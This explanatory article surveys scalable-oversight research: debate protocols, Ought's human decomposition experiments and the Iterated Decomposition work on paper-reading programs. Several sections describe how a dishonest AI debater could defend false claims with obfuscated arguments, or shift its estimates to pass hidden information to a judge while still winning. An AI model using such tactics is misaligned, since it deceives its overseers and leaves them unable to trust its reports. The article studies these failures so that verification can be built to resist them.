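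Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Two puzzle moves either match or don't, but two summaries of a trial can agree in different words or differ on one detail that matters. A model can judge whether the summaries agree, but it will sometimes be wrong. The position of the puzzle's disks also gives the next model call all the context it needs, which is rare in research.

Meyerson and colleagues began to extend the method by having some models propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication also has definite answers. They left open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that is too hard to find.

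Research is easier than the puzzle in that it can tolerate some errors. A single wrong move ruins the puzzle, but if nine of ten trials agree, misreading one may not change the conclusion. This tolerance becomes especially important when errors are deliberate.

### Debate as a walk down one path

Voting offers little protection against a system that is trying to reach a false conclusion, since copies of that system may all give the same false answer. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses a second system to look for the falsehood. One system, Alice, defends an answer, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Alice splits the answer into subclaims and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then splits that subclaim, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to settle.

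*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that uses a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge only has to look up the version and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

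If each claim splits into ten and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has a million smallest claims, but the debate reaches only one of them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes contrasted this with iterated amplification, in which the model delegates all the subtasks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a shortcut is needed because an AI system's own computation may be short even though a version that people could judge is far too long for the system to write out.

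One path is enough if Bob knows where the false claim is, because he can lead the judge to it. Alice would then lose if she lied, so training would teach her not to. The original proof formalized this by showing that a judge with limited computing power could settle problems far too hard to solve unaided. But it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which would always let Bob find the false claim.

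### When nobody can find the false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found several ways for debaters to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy does not know how the debate continued.

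Researchers studying debate could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false steps, so the debater arguing against it can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for producing such arguments, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues:

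- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these lines is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Neither debater knows which. Alice can split each line in the same way, which gives four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Bob has to guess the right branch ten times in a row, so he reaches the false claim about 0.1% of the time. If the judge checked 100 of the claims at random, the chance of finding it would be about 10%.

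The judge cannot reject every argument in which Bob is sure there is an error but can't find it, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, almost every step the judge examines is true.

Some obfuscated arguments are easy to recognize. Suppose a quick test shows that a large number has factors, but neither debater can find one. Alice can claim that the number has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form, since failing to find a factor in a range is weak evidence that none exists when factors are so hard to find. But for every physics problem they studied, they could construct false arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones.

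Long chains also put honest arguments at a disadvantage, because small doubts about each step add up. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a small claim to favor the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. When an expert turns knowledge gained from long experience into steps the judge can follow, the argument becomes much longer, and the expert's own understanding may no longer help find an error in it.

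They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a false one. This is possible if the argument is short, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. The problem also affects iterated amplification, because a tree of subtasks can contain questions that the model cannot answer.

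### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to state how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
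3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

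Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false, and so be sure that the conclusion is wrong, while rating each subclaim 90% likely to be true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so she earns almost nothing even though Bob never found the flaw.

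This protection can also make the protocol reject an honest argument. Suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities, and the largest error Alice could show would again be 10 points. The protocol cannot distinguish the two debates, so it rejects both arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion.

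Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. The bound must hold however the errors are combined. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose a report concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion would be overturned if one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, were flawed. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. This gives ρ = 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion. If the wrong step is chosen at random, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 100.

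The main theorem guarantees that Alice can win honestly against any Bob if she has a stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim in it. It also guarantees that if she is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can hold her reward close to zero on average, even when her decomposition is unstable. The protocol therefore gives up some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones. Three additional authors found an error in the original 2025 proof's definition of stability and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

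Several conditions limit how useful this is in practice. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant for. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. The bound on his computation also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. In online comments on the work, Irving, now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, added that the debaters have to be similar. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to use arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

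### New protocols in autumn 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits a claim and says which subclaims are true. If Bob can show that the decomposition is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim to dispute, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument.

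Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favorable are not, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can reject the argument as too sensitive to a single error.

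Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of doing so at all d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he catches a lie about once in 1,024 debates, so about 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time, even if every claim splits into 99 and the full tree has about 9.5 billion smallest claims. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas in prover-estimator debate it holds only on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

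Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgments but no information about how they reach them. Any such protocol needs at least about ρᵈ judgments. New debate rules alone therefore cannot make long, fragile arguments easy to check.

If the conclusion about iron rests on most of a dozen trials, it can survive an error in one of them. If it rests on the only trial in people who aren't anemic, it is fragile, but a person can check that trial directly. The difficult arguments are both long and fragile, such as a calculation in which each of hundreds of estimates depends on the one before.

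Both debate protocols assume that at least one debater argues honestly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its verifier questions a single AI system, then restores it to a saved state before asking another question. The system has no memory of its replies to other questions, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit them.

The method needs a computation whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgments behind it are wrong. If up to 5% of the judgments can be wrong without changing the result, then a false result means that more than 5% are wrong, and 60 random checks will find at least one wrong judgment about 95% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on how robust the computation is, not on its length.

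In a small test, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgments to check computations that used up to 67 million judgments. The judgments came from a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The method needs a complete description of the computation in advance, much as the million-step experiment needed a known list of moves. It also fails if the AI system can store information somewhere the verifier does not reset.

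### What a correct verdict leaves out

These protocols can make a false conclusion hard to defend, but a debate can mislead the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win with true statements. The debater can choose which true statements to present, and in what order, to influence what the judge believes about some other question.

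One version of debate with cross-examination allows a debater's estimates to be slightly inaccurate. By shifting each estimate a little within the allowed error, the debater can convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent shifts in one direction limits this strategy, but it requires more work from the verifier and doesn't prevent selective use of true evidence.

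Human error is a more basic problem. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier theory for assuming that debaters already know how the judge decides, when in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where a model sees the correct answer after each prediction, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. They showed that in debate, k wrong verdicts can force many times k mistakes. They also found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

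Errors shared by judges do the same kind of damage as errors shared by voting models. Irving noted that if people are systematically biased, even judging every branch of the tree would give the wrong answer, so a shortcut through the tree cannot be expected to give the right one. He was especially concerned about using these methods to supervise automated safety research, since people like to be optimistic that a new safety method will work. He also thought that most later experiments on scalable oversight had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments, so not finding any is weak evidence that they are rare.

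## Experiments with people who each see one piece

From 2018 through 2019, Ought tested decomposition mainly on people because language models could not yet do the subtasks well. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a system using GPT-2 that split questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools is the youngest?", searched Google for the pieces and combined the results. It answered about 30% of such questions correctly. Ought also trained models to break down estimation questions, such as "How much do all the world's beards weigh?", but the models' steps matched people's only 15% of the time.

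### Why people could stand in for models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that methods such as debate depend on how well people reason, and that research on this should not wait for better models. Machine learning safety research often used simple tasks such as video games, where problems with human judgment might never appear. They proposed running the same procedures with people in every role. They guessed that debate would work only with judges above some level of ability, because debaters could learn to exploit the biases of weaker judges.

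Ought had a more specific reason to experiment with people, because iterated amplification trains a model on records of people doing subtasks, and Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn thinking into training data. If people could not do useful work in small pieces, a model that imitated them would have nothing good to learn. Participants also faced the most important restriction, since a person given one subquestion lacks the same context that a model would.

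People are imperfect stand-ins for copies of a model. Copies have the same knowledge and habits, while many of Ought's participants were strangers with different skills. People also need minutes to read what a model can read in seconds.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a game called Relay for Ought. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, an online collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Players could organize the work however they liked. The handoffs continued until someone found an answer that the Project Euler website accepted.

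The 103 volunteers began 40 problems and solved four of them in a total of 48 hours of work. The organizers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, while the relay used 12 hours of work for each problem it solved. This comparison is unfair to the relay because the players divided their time among so many problems. They took 288 turns, or about seven per problem, and 15 problems got no more than five. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either.

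| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with good progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by only 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

The organizers did not time the same players working alone, so the solo estimate is rough. Ought acknowledged that some players could not have solved these problems under any conditions, which makes it harder to attribute failures to the format.

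The longest chain probably failed because of one line of code. The program for Pandigital Step Numbers recorded which digits each number contained, and that line marked the first digit as missing. The mistake was still there when the 41st player finished. A player had to understand both the problem and the program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that. The players also had no independent attempts to compare, so a mistake could stay in the code until someone noticed it.

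One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes could take the whole turn. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. According to a less favorable, second-hand account, the notes were mostly useless, and someone, usually the same person, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn.

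To cope, players marked the notes that others could skip, wrote tests for parts of the program and spent some turns tidying up instead of coding. Ought observed that people needed several turns to learn that helping the next player could be more useful than working on the problem themselves.

### Reading questions in Mosaic

Ought's web app Mosaic enforced the separation that Relay left to the players. Each participant saw one question and could answer it or ask subquestions, which went to other people. Ought (2018) had suggested that a human manager could assign the work in the first group experiments. Assigning it by hand proved harder than expected, so a developer added a scheduler that assigned questions automatically.

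In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, or roughly 12 times as long, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. This ratio was a first rough estimate of how much harder the work becomes when nobody can see the whole question. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It hesitated to draw conclusions about factored cognition, which seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of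 the problem.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limits on how much they could read and write, such as 400 characters. It also introduced oracles, participants who had full background information and unlimited time. Oracles answered the subquestions that people could clearly have split further, leaving the other participants those where this was less certain. This saved a lot of work, but any success would depend on Ought having judged correctly which parts were safe to skip.

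### Judging experts without reading the text

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers. For example, it would ask a group which of two words was the better answer, instead of asking it to list the nouns in a sentence. Ought reasoned that if experts or models can already produce good answers, a group only needs to recognize them.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic on the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge decided which answer to trust, under the same rules. The experts could not lie about what the review said or where a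 quote appeared in it, so the judges could rely on those statements.

Ought could not show that this method reliably identified the honest expert. One tree was still unfinished after two months, although 22 people had worked on its 42 subquestions in 195 assignments. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path to explore, much as in debate. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, so Ought began looking into giving each subtask to several people and letting them vote.

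Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies as they played. Many of the tactics they found were specific to the game's rules or to the album reviews, so Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies. One idea was to have the experts lay out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it, and the next experiment took a similar form.

### Claim trees about film reviews

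In January 2020, Ought reported on arguments about film reviews from the critic Roger Ebert's website. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree, which lays out an argument as a main claim, supporting subclaims and the evidence for each. The evidence was short quotes from the review. A different expert added rebuttal quotes, which might show that the review did not support a subclaim or that a supporting quote meant something else in context.

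Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes, while others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals. This second group estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review, and Ought tried to show each person only one step of a tree.

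At least four people gave a probability for each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold. Ought rejected the whole claim if any step failed. This rule can catch a false argument by a single flaw, but it can easily reject true arguments too. If judges pass each of four sound steps 80% of the time, independently, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

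Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where a tree had 4.2 steps on average. For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that were accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
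|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The first two rows add up to 51 trees, apparently because they include two that Ought otherwise left out for having too few judgments.

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so they needed the quotes to tell true claims from false ones. Splitting the argument further, from depth 1 to depth 2, made little difference. The method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Some depth-2 judges also had up to 600 characters to read instead of 400. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that judging an argument in several steps works better than judging it in one.

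Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results. At depth 2, using the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% lowered precision to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Using the median judgment with a threshold of 75% also gave a precision of 0.60, but recall fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55, barely better than rejecting everything. Measuring the method's accuracy would require a new set of trees, with the settings fixed in advance.

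The best setting used the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so it nearly gave every judge a veto. A tree had about 32 judgments, and one person who rated a single step well below 23% could cause the whole claim to be rejected. This worked better than averaging because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average probability was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

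### How a quote loses its context

Ought then examined individual errors with the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. Nine false claims had passed, and in eight of these cases judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

One example concerns a review of *The East*, a 2013 film about a group of activists. The false claim, in simplified form, was that the activists are in high school. The tree contained two quotes as evidence, one describing the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other saying that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats".

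A judge who sees only these words has good reason to accept the claim, since "kids" and "brats" could refer to teenagers. But the reviewer uses the words as insults for immature adults in their twenties. Someone who reads the whole review can work this out from several details, including that one member of the group is a college graduate.

Ought described the problem with two probabilities. If S is the claim, q is the quote and t is the full text of the review, then:

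P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The judge can estimate only the first probability, but the truth of the claim depends on the second. The rebuttal was supposed to close this gap, but it could quote only 200 characters, and the clues to the members' ages were scattered through a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long. Quoting the line about the college graduate would show that one member was an adult, but not how old the others were. The judges therefore passed the step, and the method accepted a false claim.

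More votes would not have helped, because every judge saw the same two quotes. Ought suggested letting the rebutter write a claim, such as "these characters are adults", and support it with quotes of its own. This would restore the context, but only because the rebutter has read the whole review and knows what the judge is missing.

In another tree, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to support the main claim. The rebutter could not point this out, because no quote from the review could show that the argument lacked evidence.

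The method also rejected 12 true claims. In six cases, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. For example, one review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, but no single sentence is, so a few short quotes cannot convey the praise. The experts' mistakes in writing claims and choosing evidence contributed to eight of the 12 errors.

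### What larger or better-trained groups might change

These experiments are good evidence of how small groups with little practice fail, but much weaker evidence about decomposition in general. Stuhlmüller explained that the early experiments were meant to improve the setup, which changed a lot from week to week, and that scaling up sooner would have been a mistake. The unfinished Pitchfork tree had only 42 subquestions, and nobody knows whether a much larger tree would recover the context that small trees lose or lose even more.

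Before anyone played Relay, one researcher who is hopeful about decomposition predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long with decomposition as it would take one person. The result gave them little reason to change their mind.

Training would probably fix some of the problems. Relay players learned to leave clearer notes, and a stable team could agree on how to divide its time. Using models instead of people would remove other problems, since reading a ten-page document would no longer use up a whole turn. But a judge who sees only the two quotes about *The East* would still need more of the review, or someone who knows which part of it to pass on.

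Success on these tasks would also have left open whether the approach works on harder problems. Ought's staff had chosen the claims in the claim-tree experiment to suit small trees, so harder claims might have given worse results. Stuhlmüller pointed out that most of Ought's examples split a specific problem, such as an estimate, into its parts. To go far beyond what one person can do, people would have to write down general methods for learning and reasoning with new concepts, which he thought was harder to get right.

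Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as the natural continuation of this work. Language models could now do the subtasks, and Ought could test its ideas on questions that researchers wanted answered.

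## Debugging a program that reads scientific papers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Ought built and fixed programs that answer questions about scientific papers, as part of its work on Elicit. The paper is the fullest worked example of decomposition applied to literature review.

The study's main model, text-davinci-002, is now outdated. It belonged to the GPT-3 family and could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 3,000 words including its answer. Most papers are longer, so the programs had to choose which passages to give the model. Current models can process a whole paper at once, though whether such gains last in stronger models is a separate question. The team's method for finding faults is more relevant today than its accuracy figures.

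### The workflow

Iterated decomposition is a procedure for a developer who is improving a program made of many model calls:

1. Split the task into a few subtasks that a model can do.
2. Run the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Compare the program's answers with the correct ones.
4. For each wrong answer, look through the inputs and outputs of the subtasks to find the one that failed.
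5. Improve that subtask by splitting it further, adding context or examples, or rewording its instructions.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program is good enough or the time and computing budget run out.

For each reference answer, two workers on a data-labeling platform each wrote a version. An Ought worker then reviewed both and wrote the final one, often with substantial changes. The team also corrected mistakes it noticed in these answers during evaluation. These corrections may have slightly favored the programs, since people are more likely to re-examine a reference answer when a program disagrees with it.

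### What ICE records

Step 4 requires an execution trace. Ought (2022) released a free tool for this in October 2022, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE). Developers write the decomposition as a Python program, which Ought calls a recipe. According to the project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* page, a recipe is meant to guarantee that if a person did each step well in isolation, the overall answer would be good. When a recipe runs, a model or a person can do the subtasks, or a person can edit the model's suggestions.

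In *Factored Cognition Primer*, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) build a small recipe for answering questions about papers. It splits a paper into paragraphs and asks a model separately whether each one answers the question. For "What was the study population?", the model gave the first paragraph of one trial report a 2% chance and a later paragraph 47%. The recipe passes the highest-scoring paragraphs to another model call, which writes the answer. Each run saves a trace that opens in a web browser.

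ICE shows the trace in three ways. A tree lists every function call in the order it ran. A table collects all calls of one kind, so a developer can compare the model's verdicts on every paragraph of a paper. A third pane shows a single call's inputs, outputs and source code. The developer can read the exact prompt there, with colors marking the text that the program inserted. A run can contain thousands of model calls, so the table is often more practical than reading through the tree.

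### Finding the placebo

The team's first task was to decide whether a randomized trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Reviewers need this information to judge risk of bias, because a placebo that participants can't recognize is usually a stronger comparison than no treatment. The team chose this task partly because it was fairly easy.

The starting point was the method Elicit used at the time. A small ranking model, monoT5, picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. On papers set aside for testing, this method correctly identified whether a trial used a placebo for 71% of 48 trials. It described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20 trials.

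The first figure makes the method look better than it was. The team scored descriptions only for trials that had a placebo, which implies that 28 of the 48 had none. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%. Elicit's method got 14 trials wrong, all of which had a placebo, so it found only 6 of the 20 trials with one.

In all 14 cases, the selection step had missed the clearest statement that there was a placebo. In ten, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the answering step wrongly concluded that there was none. In a trial of vitamin C for sepsis, for example, the ranking model chose a paragraph comparing results in the vitamin C and placebo groups instead of the one explaining that the placebo was 5% dextrose in water. Better instructions for the answering step could not have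 helped it identify the dextrose, because it was not given that paragraph.

The team's new program took two routes to a verdict. One followed the way team members themselves read papers, by identifying the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments) and asking whether one was a placebo arm. The other asked about every paragraph separately. This is a simplified trace for a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo:

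| Subtask | Model's or program's answer |
|---|---|
| Which paragraph best describes the arms? | Paragraph 12, after comparing paragraphs in pairs |
| What were the arms? | Azithromycin and placebo |
| What did each arm receive? | The antibiotic, or the same liquid without it in an identical bottle |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
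| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
| Was there a placebo, according to each paragraph? | Yes, unclear, and so on |
| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Yes |

To describe the placebo, the program ranked the paragraphs again and gave the model several of the best ones, since papers often scatter the details. The team compared the new program with Elicit's method and three others:

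| Program | Placebo or not (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's method | 71% | 25% |
| Elicit's method with a different paragraph ranking | 65% | 10% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
| New decomposition | 98% | 65% |

The keyword rule, which uses no language model, answers "no placebo" if the paper contains words such as "open-label", and otherwise answers "placebo" if it finds words such as "placebo". The rule was right on 45 trials, and the decomposition was right on 47. The large gain over Elicit's method is therefore weak evidence that this question needed a decomposition, or even a language model. The description task is better evidence, because there the rule could only copy the first matching sentence. It got 2 of 20 right, compared with 13 for the decomposition. Reppert and colleagues also argued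 that keywords would fail on harder questions, where papers express the same fact in many ways.

The traces also showed that nearly all the improvement in classification came from asking about each paragraph, and that the route modeled on human reasoning added almost nothing. Whenever that route found an arm that looked like a placebo, the model also answered that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, so the verdict became "unclear". This answer was wrong for the azithromycin trial, where the bottles were identical, but the final answer was still right because the other route made up for the mistake. A developer who saw only the accuracy score could not have learned this, and might have wrongly assumed that such a sensible-looking route was helping.

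A single false "no" could make the paragraph route's result wrong, because the program took "no" as the result if the model found that any paragraph indicated no placebo. Over dozens of paragraphs, even a low rate of false "no" answers would add up. The program made only one error in 48 trials, so such answers must have been very rare. Allowing the model to answer "unclear" for irrelevant paragraphs probably helped.

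### Who followed the treatment

The second task was to list the trials in a paper and the arms of each trial, and to describe how well participants in each arm adhered to the treatment. Low adherence can explain why a treatment seemed to have little effect. Elicit's method answered 53% of 135 adherence questions correctly.

This was a poor start, because the papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%. Most of the errors Elicit's method made (51, or 80%) were false negatives, in which it answered "not mentioned" although the paper gave the information. In all 51, the selected paragraph did not contain the answer.

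The team then tested this diagnosis by giving the answering step the correct passages and leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose to 77%. This is stronger evidence than reading a trace because it shows how much a perfect selection step would improve accuracy. Even with perfect selection, the answering step would still get 23% of the questions wrong.

To improve selection, the team used the model's willingness to give up. For each paragraph, the program measured how readily text-davinci-002 would respond with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens of that sentence, the score is

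exp((1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token. A low score means that the model resists saying the answer is missing, so the paragraph is probably relevant. The program kept all paragraphs below a threshold, in their original order, instead of only the best one. The share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%.

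The remaining errors often came from the answering step. For one trial, the model's answer described compliance as good but left out that patients consumed about 400 kcal of the supplement a day. The team added worked examples to the prompt, each with a question, a passage and an expert's answer, to show how much detail to include. Accuracy reached 70% with these examples.

Several other changes looked just as reasonable but did not help with adherence:

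| Program | Trials listed | Arms listed | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's method | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, then a second pass to remove paragraphs | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection with examples | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| New selection with examples, then a second pass | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| New selection, with context added to each paragraph | 65% | 75% | 54% |
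| New selection, with examples for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% |

In the second pass, the model looked at all the selected paragraphs together and dropped those it classed as unnecessary. For listing trials, this raised precision from 14% to 29% but cut recall from 77% to 54%. Adding context meant inserting explanations in square brackets, such as what "the program" referred to. This helped the model identify trials and arms better than Elicit's method did, but most passages on adherence were already clear, and the additions made them harder to use.

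The most accurate program used the same two steps as Elicit's method, selecting passages and then answering. It improved because the team refined those steps, while adding more steps mostly made adherence answers worse. Decomposition was useful here because it helped the team see which part to work on. The results do not show that splitting the task further made the answers more accurate.

The improved program also made different mistakes. False negatives fell from 51 to 18, but false positives rose from 6 to 12. In four cases the model answered the wrong question. For one experiment on alcohol, it reported that participants were sober at the start and watched a documentary about South Africa. Reppert and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.006 for the overall gain by treating the 135 answers as independent. Many of the answers came from the same papers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker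 than the p-value suggests.

Some of the reported sample sizes are also unclear. The results for the placebo task cover 48 trials, but according to the appendix, the test set has 61. The stated sample for the tasks of listing trials and arms is 50, but the reported score of 55% cannot come from 50 right-or-wrong judgments.

### Questions about language research

The published counts of placebo errors (14) and adherence errors match the test scores exactly, so the diagnosed errors seem to come from the papers used for testing. The team based the placebo program on its reading of a separate set of papers. But if it had also studied the test errors before choosing its fixes, the final scores would be too favorable.

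This makes the third task a useful check, because the team reused its adherence methods in a different field. QASPER contains 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing, with answers by experts in the field. The team sampled 100 questions, leaving out those that required a table or figure. Elicit's method answered 38% correctly, the new selection step raised this to 55%, and adding examples to the answering step raised it to 69%. The second pass again did not help, scoring 53%.

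The four methods ranked in the same order as on adherence, which suggests that the improvements were not specific to medical trials. The team counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the expert's. A stricter measure, based on how many words the two answers share, gave lower scores but also showed a gain, from 15% to 32%.

### Finding a fault without the answer

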